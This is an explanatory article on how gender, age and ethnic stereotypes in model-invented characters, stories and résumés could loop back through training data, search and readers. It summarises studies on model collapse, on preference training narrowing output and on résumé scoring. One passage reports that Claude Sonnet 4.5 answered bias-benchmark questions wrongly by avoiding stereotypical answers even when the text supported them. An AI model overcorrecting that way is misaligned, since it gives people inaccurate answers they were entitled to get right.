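# Reinforcement of social bias through fictional data generated by language models

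## How invented text can carry a bias back to models and people

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write about people who do not exist, such as characters in stories, applicants on sample résumés and patients in practice cases for medical students. These descriptions often reflect familiar stereotypes. Reinforcement of social bias through fictional data is the process in which those stereotypes feed back through training data, search results or human readers and make later text more stereotyped. Researchers have measured parts of this process in some detail, but it is much less certain whether one part leads to the next outside the laboratory.

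In a hypothetical case, a firm that builds websites for clinics asks a language model for a thousand short biographies of nurses to fill its templates. The request doesn't specify the nurses' sex, and the model makes 970 of them women. The real share in the United States is about 87%, the reference figure used in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026). The firm publishes the biographies, a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) collects them, and the developer of the next model adds them to its training text. That model learns from a web where a slightly larger share of nurses are women than before, exaggerates the share slightly, and makes 980 out of a thousand nurses women. A chatbot with a search function also bases its description of a typical nurse on one of the pages, and a teacher who has read a few of them writes a class exercise about a nurse named Sarah.

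Going by one audit, the example overstates the first step for text. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) examined the workers that four models invented for 41 occupations and found women over-represented among nurses by only a small margin, because the baseline share of women was already so high that there was little room to exceed it. By contrast, six image models in *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) drew every nurse as a woman.

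### Where a model's inventions come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that produce these probabilities, to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the probabilities are close to the frequencies in the training text. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" nine times in ten, the model gives "she" a probability of roughly 90%. To write, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

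Training text can establish the answer to a factual question, but not whether an invented nurse is Maria or Mark. The request doesn't specify this either, so the model generates a name or pronoun based on the frequencies it learned in training, and the rest of the biography usually agrees with it.

Those frequencies come from text, which is already a skewed record of the world. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared US employment statistics for 220 occupations with the public training text of an open model called OLMo and with OLMo's own output. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones in the training text, and women were scarcer there than in actual employment. The output of the base model (the model after this first, general training) closely matched the text, but women were even scarcer in it.

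### Bias, baselines and amplification

*Synthetic data* is data that a model produced rather than data recorded from people or the world. *Fictional data* is synthetic text about people, characters or events that the model made up, such as stories, résumés and biographies. A *social bias* is a systematic difference in how a body of text or a decision represents, describes or treats groups of people. Identifying one requires a stated baseline. The *human baseline* is what people write when given the same task, or what official statistics show.

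Output *reproduces* a bias if its skew matches the baseline's and *amplifies* it if its skew is larger. Against US employment figures, a model that makes 87% of its nurses women reproduces the profession's skew, and one that makes 97% women amplifies it by ten percentage points. The result depends on the baseline chosen. The output of OLMo's base model has nearly the same skew as its training text but is clearly skewed compared with the labour market. A reader who thinks fiction should show men and women equally would object to the 87% as well.

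A bias can also run against the traditional direction. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten models wrote stories about workers, and all ten included more women than either US labour statistics or people's stereotypes would predict. In 35 of 106 occupations, at least 80% of the stories had a female character, while only five occupations had as high a share of male characters.

### Why a model can exaggerate what it learned

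Whether generated text amplifies a bias depends partly on how the software picks words. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) uses a toy example of photographs of women in healthcare, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A program that always chooses the likelier label calls every woman a nurse, while one that draws labels in proportion to their probability calls two thirds of them nurses and leaves the skew unchanged. Text generators can fall anywhere between these two extremes. Developers often lower the "temperature", a setting that shifts probability toward likely tokens, or exclude the least likely tokens altogether.

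The way an ordinary language model chooses its words has only a small measured effect on who appears in its stories. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 write stories about 60 occupations. Always choosing the most likely token raised the share of female protagonists from 78.6% to 81.7%. Thaler's team likewise found that sampling settings and prompt wording together explained less than 3% of the variation in OLMo's output. The effect is larger in diffusion language models, a newer type that starts from a row of blanks and fills them in out of order. One of them, LLaDA, assigned a 66% probability to a manager being female, but its default procedure produced a female manager in only 21% of stories. The procedure tends to reject less likely words after drawing them, and it fills in male-leaning context before it reaches the first pronoun.

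Later training matters more. Developers fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. They then usually add preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and the model learns to produce answers like the preferred ones. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people favor text that feels familiar when they make these comparisons. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters still scored an answer as more helpful when a base model assigned it a higher probability.

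The mathematics in *Verbalized Sampling* shows what such a tilt does. Let α be the weight that raters give to familiarity, and β the strength of the tether that keeps the tuned model close to the base model. Among answers of equal merit, the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's raised to the power

γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α puts γ above 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens every gap between likely and unlikely text. Suppose two biographies differ only in the nurse's sex, with base odds of 87 to 13 in favour of the woman. If γ were 2, a value used here only for illustration, those odds would rise from about 6.7 to 1 to 45 to 1, and the woman's share from 87% to 98%. The estimates of α (0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model) come from ratings of general assistant answers, not of biographies of nurses. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities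 and Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different route, proving that when groups of people disagree, preference training makes the majority's favourite far more frequent than its share of support.

The narrowing is easy to find in fiction. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew sixteen stories per prompt from successive versions of OLMo 3. The effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 after later training. An automated judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time, so the training was working as the developers intended. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four recent models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "lighthouse". "Elias" was about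 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels. Yet only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's later training data contained any of the eleven words. A small set of examples had an outsized effect, so counting words in the training text is not enough to predict what a model will invent. Banning the most common names does not help much either. When Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) did so in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, the models settled on new ones.

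Narrowing does not always exaggerate the existing skew. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3 write about fictional workers in 15 occupations after each stage of its training. The odds of a female character rose to 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after a last stage on tasks with checkable answers. The fine-tuning data cannot account for this, because female words outnumbered male ones there by only 7.7% and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, the models under-represented white workers by about 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and over-represented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. Exaggerating the majority would not produce this pattern. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse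 and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that, on some datasets, the output of some models is more varied than the human text it should match.

### Three loops and four steps

Invented text can carry a bias back to models and people by three routes. In the *training loop*, a model's output becomes training data for the same model or a later one. In the *retrieval loop*, someone publishes the output, and another model finds it by search and repeats it, with no retraining. In the *reader loop*, people pick up a bias from a model's output and carry it into their own writing or decisions. A *round* is one pass through a loop, from producing text to learning from it. All three loops require the same four steps.

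| Step | Training loop | Retrieval loop | Reader loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed output | A model writes too many female nurses | The same | The same |
| Spread | The biographies enter a training set | The pages appear in search results | People come across the biographies |
| Uptake | A model learns the skew from them | Another model repeats them in its answers | Readers' expectations or habits shift |
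| Stronger skew in the next round | The new model writes even more female nurses | The new answers lean further than the pages did | Readers' own texts or decisions lean further than before |

Evidence that one step of the feedback loop occurs does not establish that the whole loop does. A skewed story may never be published. If it is, a developer's quality filter may remove it, or it may be too small a share of the trillions of tokens in the training data to affect the model. Even when models do learn from such stories, the bias stays at the same level if each round only reproduces the last. Taori and Hashimoto proved that amplification can stay within a fixed limit over any number of rounds, provided that people keep adding fresh data and the model's output is about as skewed as its training data.

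The last step is the easiest to misread. If the next model writes more female nurses, the cause may be its fine-tuning, as it seems to have been for OLMo 3, rather than the old biographies. A clean test compares two models that differ only in whether they learned from the invented text. Tests of readers and search likewise need a comparison group that was never exposed to it. A complete loop requires all four steps for the same bias, with the growth in the last step traceable to the text from the first.

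In laboratory chains, researchers pass the output of one model to the next by hand, so these experiments can show that a closed loop would amplify a bias, but not that such a loop exists on the web. The evidence for that tends to be partial. For example, *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) mentions AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks that crowded the real birds out of image search results. This example shows only that generated images spread, and it doesn't concern a social group.

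### Model collapse, and who disappears first

The best-known result about training loops is that models can lose variety when trained on other models' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, defined *model collapse* as a degenerative process in which one model's output pollutes the next model's training data, so that later models misrepresent reality. Models lose rare content in early collapse, and by late collapse their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has hardly any variety.

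The main cause is that a finite sample can miss rare cases by chance. Suppose one nurse in a thousand in the original text is a man who works in a small minority language. The chance that a batch of a thousand biographies contains no such nurse is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If the next model learns only from that batch, it has no example of such a nurse and, in the idealised case, cannot produce one. Each later round can lose more of the remaining rare types in the same way, while common types almost never disappear. Shumailov and colleagues connect this to fairness, noting that low-probability events "are often relevant to marginalized groups", though they did not measure any social bias.

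In the idealised case, this kind of loss leaves a single type of nurse, and the chance of ending on a given type equals its original share, which is 87% for women and 13% for men. The average share across many chains therefore stays the same, and each chain takes hundreds of rounds, at a thousand biographies each, to lose one type. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, confirm for simple distributions that forgetting takes a long time when samples are large. The exaggeration described earlier can be much faster. A model that squared the odds in every round would raise the share of women from 87% to more than 99.9% in two rounds. Systematic exaggeration is therefore the bigger worry for a bias against a sizeable group, though chance alone may be enough to remove very small groups.

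Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it rewrite the whole dataset, fine-tuned the next copy on the result, and repeated the process. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. By the ninth round, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits in various colours. The damage was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round. Part of the decline may be due to their use of beam search, which generates text by looking for highly probable sequences. Taori and Hashimoto found this method much less stable than plain sampling.

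In later work, the outcome depends on whether developers keep real data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes the loss of variety as inevitable when synthetic data replace all real data in every round, and repeats the argument that this loss may affect small languages and marginalized communities earlier and more severely. A review of the field in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) finds that accumulating old real data alongside synthetic data prevents complete collapse, which is closer to how a developer with an archive of the older web would work. The starkest loss of a social group so far occurred in one of Wyllie's experiments on celebrity photographs, where the minority group disappeared completely. Each round's models learned from synthetic faces and from labels that the previous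 round had assigned.

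## Animal stories in which female characters almost disappear

Female characters almost disappear from animal stories in a single round of generation. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six language models continue a story about a talking animal whose sex the prompt did not specify. Of the 23,800 animals in the resulting stories, 9,673 were male and 513 were female. The models called the rest "it" or repeated "the bear" or "the pig".

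The researchers chose talking animals for three reasons. Stories about them are popular and help shape children's early ideas about gender. Earlier work on human authors had found more gender bias in stories about animals than in stories about people. The researchers also guessed that developers had done little about bias in animal stories, because they had faced far more criticism over fictional doctors and flight attendants.

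### The prompt and the count

Each model completed an unfinished line, such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving", in up to three sentences. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the place was a river, farm, kitchen or store. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Mistral Medium 3.1, and a small version of the open model OLMo 3. The team ran every combination of animal and place 50 times at each of three temperatures (two for Claude).

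The researchers used pronouns to identify each character's gender. They used FastCoref, a program that works out which character or object each pronoun refers to, because "it" in a story about a bear may refer to a jar of honey. They checked the program by labelling 200 stories by hand, 50 from each of its four categories (masculine, feminine, neutral and no pronoun), and found that it was right about 190. Its published error rates imply that all ten mistakes were stories wrongly labelled feminine. If the same error rate holds for the whole collection, the true number of female animals is closer to 410 than 513.

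Overall, 40.6% of the stories had a male animal and 2.2% a female one. Another 38.2% used a neutral pronoun and 19% used no pronoun. The models differed widely, as the table shows. Its last column gives the male share of only those animals that had a gender.

| Who wrote the stories | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Male share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
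| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |
| All six models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 92% |
| 1,327 people, river only | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 75% |

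The characters' gender depended heavily on their species. Two thirds of the dogs were male, as were 62.3% of the bears and 53.5% of the rabbits. Out of 3,400 stories about each animal, only 43 had a female rabbit, 19 a female dog and 8 a female bear. Cats made up more than half of the female characters, but even GPT-5.1's cats were male about twice as often as female (14.7% against 7%), and most had no gender. Birds were neutral 96.3% of the time. Mistral's model produced nine female animals in 4,200 stories, all cats. Claude was the only model to produce at least one female of every species.

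Where the story took place made less difference. The researchers included the kitchen partly because of its feminine associations, yet only 1.8% of the kitchen stories had a female animal, compared with 2.8% of the river stories. Temperature also had little effect, as with sampling settings in the stories about workers.

### How people complete the same story

The figures for people come from an earlier project by Walsh and The Pudding, a data journalism site. In *Bears Will Be Boys*, Samora, Pera-McGhee and Diehm (2025) gave readers almost the same line, always with the river as the destination. The instructions presented the task as a repeat of a 1980s study of "our predictive tendencies" and did not mention gender. Of the 1,327 people who answered, 578 gave their gender as female, 413 as male and 46 as non-binary.

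Male animals make up a similar share of the animals in the models' stories (40.6%) and the people's (39.9%), but the female share is only 2.2% in the models' stories, compared with 13.4% in the people's. As a result, among animals with a gender, about 95% of the models' are male, compared with about 75% of the people's.

However, this comparison sets the models' stories about four places against people's stories about one. For their formal test, Finkley and colleagues used only the 5,950 river stories, in which the models' male share is 31.6%, clearly below the people's. The close match in the overall figures is therefore partly a coincidence that comes from adding farms, kitchens and stores, and from averaging models whose male shares run from 11.5% to 65.2%. The shortage of female characters holds up better. In the river stories it shrinks from a factor of six to nearly five, and no model's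 female share reached 4% overall.

The survey has weaknesses as a human baseline. The Pudding recruited its own readers through social media and email, offering them a chance to win merchandise. People who follow a data journalism site may think about gender more than most people do. If so, the gap between models and the general public is smaller than it looks. The results also apply only to English. In Spanish, for example, the word for frog is always grammatically feminine, and Estonian has no gendered pronouns to count.

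Published books provide a second baseline. Samora and colleagues read about 300 popular picture books, roughly 30 for each decade since 1950 plus a group of older classics, and recorded the gender the text gave each important animal character. Of more than 800 animals, 66.1% were male and 31.3% female. Among the 13 species that appeared in at least ten books, only birds, ducks and cats were more often female. Excluding the few neutral characters, about 68% were male, a lower share than among the survey's respondents and much lower than in the models' stories. The models therefore amplify the male skew relative to both baselines, though a leading character in a popular book is not quite the same as an animal in a three-sentence continuation.

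The skew in books is old. Walsh, writing in Publishers Weekly, found no clear improvement over the last 25 years and described a 2011 study, led by the sociologist Janice McCabe, of more than 5,600 children's books from the twentieth century. Female human characters became steadily more common in those books, but female animals did not. According to the South China Morning Post, 7.5% of the books had female animal leads, while more than 23% had male ones. Walsh also quotes a children's book editor from the 1970s on the appeal of animals: "You don't have to determine if it's a girl or boy". Publishers were therefore using animals to avoid the question of gender decades before language models existed, yet most of their animals were still male.

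### Whether neutral wording is to blame

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers try to prevent gender bias by training models to use neutral language. They think this training erases female characters but leaves male ones in place, hence the title *Neutrality Bites*. In a release from the University of Washington (2026), Walsh calls this "our hypothesis" and adds that outsiders can only probe the models, which are largely proprietary.

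Earlier findings make the hypothesis plausible. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, asked a large Anthropic model to fill in missing pronouns in sentences about workers, such as a nurse whose shift was about to end. When told to avoid stereotypes and to first reason about how to do so, it mostly chose neutral pronouns, although nobody had suggested them. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found a similar tendency in six open models. They asked for pronouns for people with a certain physical feature, such as a moustache or long hair, and varied whether the prompt mentioned gender or looked like a test question. In roughly half of the cases, this changed the preferred pronoun, typically from "he" to "they".

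Common tests of bias also reward noncommittal answers. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) includes questions such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. If the text doesn't contain the answer, the correct response is "unknown". Anthropic ran BBQ on one of the six models, according to its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model scored only 82.2% on questions where the text did contain the answer, because it avoided stereotypical answers even when they were right. This suggests overcorrection, though in multiple-choice questions rather than in fiction.

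Neutral wording can account for only part of the drop in female animals. In the river stories, the models gave a gender to 34.4% of the animals. If they had divided those animals between male and female as people did, about 8.6% of all the animals would have been female, but only 2.8% were. More frequent neutral wording would explain less than half of the drop from the people's 13.4%. The rest comes from a stronger preference for males when the models do choose a gender.

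Dogs are the clearest example. The models made 0.6% of their dogs female across all four places, while people made 12.7% of theirs female. Neutral wording can't explain the difference, because the models used it for dogs less often than people did in the river stories (35.9% against 43.3%).

The differences between models also suggest that neutral wording mostly hides an existing male default, though six models provide only weak evidence about causes. If neutral wording were the main cause, the models that used it most should have the fewest female characters. OLMo 3 used neutral wording most often of the six but had the second-highest share of female animals, while Gemini and GPT-5.1 used it less often than people did and still made fewer than 2% of their animals female. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, the neutral share fell by 24 percentage points and the male share rose by 25, while the female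 share did not rise.

The kind of neutral wording the models used is another difficulty for the hypothesis. Training meant to make models fair to people would probably teach them to use "they", which Gao and Kreiss found was becoming more common. But in the animal stories, the models used "they" for a single animal only twice, while about 3% of the survey's respondents did so. The models also repeated the animal's name less often than people did (19% against 26%) and used "it" far more often (about 38% of stories against 17%). "It" is the ordinary English pronoun for an animal, so the models may have been following the way people write about real bears and birds.

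Finkley and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out differences in the models' original training data or design. One of their six models, OLMo 3, would allow a direct test because its developers have published its training data and the versions saved after each stage of training. Gadhia's team used those versions to show that later training made more of the model's invented workers female. Finkley and colleagues tested only a finished version, but giving the line about the bear to the versions Gadhia's team used would show whether female animals disappear during later training or were already missing from the base model's stories.

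### When the characters are human

Stories about people can have a different gender balance, even when the same model writes them. GPT-4o made 2.8% of its animals female, but it was also one of the ten models in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* whose invented workers were mostly women. The paper also included an older model, GPT-2 XL, which predates the heavy use of preference training and gave 82% of its stories a male lead. This contrast is consistent with later training having raised the number of women, though GPT-2 XL differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. In the newer models, the ranking of occupations from most female to most male still matched people's stereotypes more closely than it matched actual employment.

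Other studies of stories about workers find a similar lean towards women, but its size varies widely. Laura Spillner (2024), cited by Finkley and colleagues, found too many women in ChatGPT's stories about typically female jobs and in some about typically male ones. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (Dimgba, Oba and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model tested over-represented women, but the overall gap between the sexes was only about 2%.

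A small change of plot can reverse the skew toward male characters. In the spring of 2023, for *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, Gillespie (2024) ran each of five story prompts about 50 times on each of four systems: ChatGPT, Google's Bard and two modes of Microsoft's Bing. One prompt asked for a sketch of Riley, a bullied teenager whose gender was left open. Riley was "they" in 90 responses, "he" in 43 and "she" in 12, and 52 responses avoided pronouns almost completely. Another prompt asked for a story about someone who faces discrimination at work and goes home to cook a favourite meal, and 195 of the 200 characters were female.

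Riley's story resembles the animal stories, since most responses were neutral and the gendered ones were mainly male. However, nearly all of the gendered pronouns came from Bard and most of the neutral ones came from the other tools, so the pattern partly results from pooling different systems. More female characters are not necessarily an improvement. In the discrimination story, the character was female in nearly every response because the plot made her a victim.

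Stories with equal numbers of female and male characters could still portray them differently. Lucy and Bamman (2021), whom Finkley and colleagues also cite, found that GPT-3 tended to describe female characters by their looks and to associate male ones with power. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, compares bedtime stories written for daughters and sons, using 62,873 stories from 16 models. The prompts varied the child's sex, the narrator and the family's country of origin, and were otherwise identical. In the stories for sons, words about agency (initiative and achievement) were 8.5% more frequent than in those for daughters, and words about communion (warmth and closeness to others) were 6.7% less frequent.

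These differences are consistent but small. At the measured rates, a son would hear roughly two extra agency words in every five 150-word stories. The finding about warmth is better supported than the one about agency. When three reviewers compared 50 pairs of stories, their impressions of warmth matched the word counts fairly well, but their impressions of agency barely did. Muthukumarana and colleagues did not compare the models with human storytellers, so their results show a bias but do not show that the models amplify it.

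### Remedies, and where the stories might go

Finkley and colleagues want developers to stop treating neutrality as the best answer whenever a character's identity is unspecified. They propose further training that spreads genders, including non-binary ones, more evenly across invented characters, and audits that count neutral characters without treating them as proof of fairness. The comparison of OpenAI's two models suggests that the training is essential, because discouraging "it" alone would probably lead to more male bears.

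Someone has to decide what shares would count as an even spread. Gillespie, writing about love stories, sees no correct proportion that everyone would agree on and objects to leaving the choice to a few design teams. Users can ask for a female bear, but Gillespie considers this only a partial solution, because people often accept the default and may not notice that it is one. Someone who asks a chatbot for one story sees only one bear and, unlike a reader looking at a bookshop shelf, cannot tell that nearly all the others are male or neutral. Gillespie suggests that the software could prompt users for details about the characters before it writes, though developers may be reluctant to interrupt them.

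This evidence covers only the skewed output, which is the first step of the loop. Finkley and colleagues generated their stories for an experiment and did not train another model on them. The exact percentages may not apply to newer systems, since Anthropic alone has followed Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. Skewed stories could plausibly reach readers, because Google's Gemini Storybook writes illustrated ten-page stories on request, and parents already read its stories to their children.

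Parents may turn gender-neutral animals into male ones when they read stories aloud. Walsh describes a 1987 study in which mothers reading picture books to their children referred to animals of unstated gender as male 95% of the time. If parents now did the same with the models' neutral stories, children would hear about 95 of every 100 animals described as male, although the models wrote only 41 that way. The survey's respondents were much more willing to write "it" than those mothers were to say it, so habits may have changed since 1987. Finkley and colleagues leave the effect on readers to future work.

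## Invented résumés that make women younger and less experienced

Official statistics record workers' ages, which provides a firmer baseline for comparison than exists for the gender of fictional animals. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found no systematic age gap between working women and men in US census data from 2009 onwards. But the women were younger than the men in online pictures and in résumés that ChatGPT invented.

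### Ages in the census and online

The researchers analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. For Google, they collected the top 100 pictures for each of nearly 3,500 kinds of people, such as doctors and neighbours, and had three people judge the gender of every face and place it in one of seven age bands, such as 25–34 or 35–54. Women were on average 0.37 of a band younger than men in Google's results and 0.71 of a band younger in Wikipedia's pictures.

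People may misjudge ages, so the researchers also used photographs of celebrities with public birth dates. The women were 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb (a film and television database), 5.4 years younger in Google's results and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. These ages are correct for each person, so the skew comes from which people appear and when they were photographed. In Google's results for occupations, the gap was slightly wider for jobs with higher status and pay. The correlations were about 0.1, so status or pay explains roughly 1% of the variation.

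Text shows the same association between women and youth. A language model represents words as lists of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, roles closer to male wording, such as chairman of the board, also tended to be closer to wording about old age (a correlation of 0.87).

The census baseline is limited because no figures break down workers' ages by both gender and occupation. The researchers could compare women and men only within five broad industries. In sales, for example, women were older than men in every year studied, while Google's pictures showed men as older. The researchers also found that occupations with more women do not have younger workers overall. Neither comparison rules out a real age gap within particular jobs, such as a profession that women entered in large numbers only recently.

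### The résumé experiment

In June 2024, the team had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, invent applicants for 54 occupations, from astronaut to social worker. In each request, they gave the model one of 16 female or 16 male names, such as Allison Baker or Joe Alvarez, and asked for a date of birth, a graduation date, the number of years of relevant experience and a list of skills. The names came from an earlier audit, *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), and covered four ethnic groups. The female and male names were similar in popularity and in the age people associate with them, since an old-fashioned name alone could suggest an older applicant.

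The team generated 20 résumés for each name and occupation, for a total of 34,560, or 17,280 per gender. It also generated about 5,000 résumés without supplying a name, and asked the model to state the applicant's gender in half of these. Press reports give different figures because they count different parts of the experiment. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* gives almost 17,300 per gender, while Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* rounds the whole set to 40,000.

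On average, the named women were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. Compared with nameless applicants for the same jobs, the women were younger and the men older. When the model generated the gender itself, the men were still 1.3 years older, so the result doesn't depend on the 32 names.

Guilbeault explains in Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* that writing a résumé draws on many ideas about the person, the job and what makes a good candidate, and that any of these ideas can introduce a stereotype. He could not trace the bias to a source because developers keep their training data secret.

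### How an invented fact becomes a reason

The researchers then gave each résumé back to the same model with the job title and asked for a score from 1 to 100. With occupation and name held constant, each additional year of age raised the score by 0.04 points. Age raised men's scores more than women's, and older men received the highest scores. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men, a result missing from news reports that the model simply rated women lower.

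When a prompt for a résumé gives a language model only a name and a job, the model has to invent the applicant's age and experience, and it makes women slightly younger and slightly less experienced. These invented details appear in the résumé as facts, so when the model scores it, six years of experience rather than seven looks like a legitimate reason for a lower score. Even a scorer that ignored names completely would pass the bias on. An auditor who tested the scorer by swapping names on finished résumés would miss this bias, because the difference is in the dates.

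The "self-fulfilling loop" that Science News describes did not involve training. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and the scores had no effect on how it wrote résumés, so a second batch would have had about the same age gap as the first. Ana Macanovic, a sociologist whose commentary Science News quotes, expects such biases to intensify as more people use AI, but the experiment did not test this.

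The effect on scores is also very small. Each year of age adds 0.04 points out of 100, so the average age gap of 1.6 years amounts to about 0.06 points. Men gain another 0.04 points per year, so being 30 years older raises a man's score by about 1.2 points more than a woman's. These results are statistically clear mainly because there were so many résumés. A tiny difference could still decide a ranking of nearly equal candidates, but the model scored applicants one at a time and did not choose between them.

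It is also unclear whether the extra benefit for older men comes from the scoring. The analysis held occupation and name constant, but not the rest of the invented text. If the model invented better careers for older men than for older women, even a fair scorer would rate the men higher.

### Audits that separate writing from scoring

Armstrong and colleagues tested the two steps separately, using the older GPT-3.5. For the scoring test, they put 32 names on otherwise identical résumés in ten occupations and collected 48,000 scores. When they asked for an overall rating, résumés with white names scored about one point out of 100 higher than those with Asian, Black or Hispanic names. When they asked how likely the model was to invite the applicant to an interview, résumés with women's names scored about 0.3 points lower than those with men's, a difference that just missed the usual threshold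 for statistical significance.

Armstrong and colleagues found larger differences when the model invented the résumés. Given only a name and the fact that the applicant was seeking work in the United States, the model gave women about 16 months less experience than men. This answers one objection to the later study, which asked for a date of birth. American résumés rarely include one, so the request itself might have produced the age gap. Women had less experience even though Armstrong's team did not ask for a date of birth. However, their sample was only 320 résumés, and the gap did not appear among applicants with Asian names.

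The model also invented foreign backgrounds. Fifteen of the 80 résumés for Asian names included work or education in Asia, and some for Hispanic names included work and education in Mexico, although the researchers had chosen names unlikely to suggest immigrants. None of the résumés for white or Black names included work or education abroad. One Hispanic woman's résumé listed a green card, the US permit for permanent residents.

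In other tests of scoring, models often rate women higher. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o mini, the model that Guilbeault's team used, scored the female versions of résumés above the male versions in nine of ten fields. *Auditing the Use of Language Models* (2024) changed names and pronouns on real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and found moderate differences by race and gender. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes research in which models rated women and people of colour above white men with identical qualifications. The direction of bias in scoring varies between tests, but in both experiments with invented careers, the models gave women less experience.

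A model can invent less when the facts come from a real person. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and paired each with 40 names. They set every applicant's age at 40 and had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 write a résumé for each combination. The résumés for women and men did not differ in length or in their use of words about achievement and warmth.

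The résumés still contained traces of the applicant's gender after the researchers removed the names and replaced gendered job titles, such as "Kauffrau" (saleswoman), with neutral forms. A simple program trained on word frequencies could reliably identify which résumés had started with a female name. The clues were small preferences between German synonyms. The program was much worse at detecting Turkish names. A screening tool trained on past hiring decisions could in principle pick up the same clues, even if the employer hides applicants' names, though Leininger and colleagues measured only whether the clues were there.

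### People who searched for pictures of occupations

Guilbeault's team also tested whether online pictures change people's beliefs. In November 2023, they recruited 500 people from a nationally representative US panel, of whom 459 finished, and randomly split them into two groups. One group searched Google for pictures of 22 occupations from the same list of 54. For each occupation, they uploaded a picture, labelled the person's gender and estimated the average age of people in that job. The control group searched for things like apples and guitars, then answered questions about the occupations.

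Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. Searching may not have caused this difference, because the experiment randomized only who searched for occupations. Participants chose their own pictures, and someone who already thought of art teachers as young women may have picked a picture to match. One researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) nevertheless treats the difference as the amount by which searching widened the perceived age gap.

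The comparison with the control group gives smaller effects. When participants uploaded a picture of a woman, their age estimate was 1.75 years below the control group's, and when they uploaded one of a man, it was 0.64 years above. The control group itself estimated an average age 2.15 years lower for occupations it thought of as mostly female. This gap was 0.84 years wider in the group that searched for occupations, and that difference is a better estimate of what the pictures added. The 2.15 years are also a rough human baseline for the model's 1.6-year gap, although the human figure compares occupations and the model's compares applicants for the same job. By this measure, the model's gap was no larger than the one people already assumed.

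The evidence about hiring is harder to interpret. Control participants preferred older recruits for occupations they considered male, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 54 jobs, even though they had not searched for pictures of workers.

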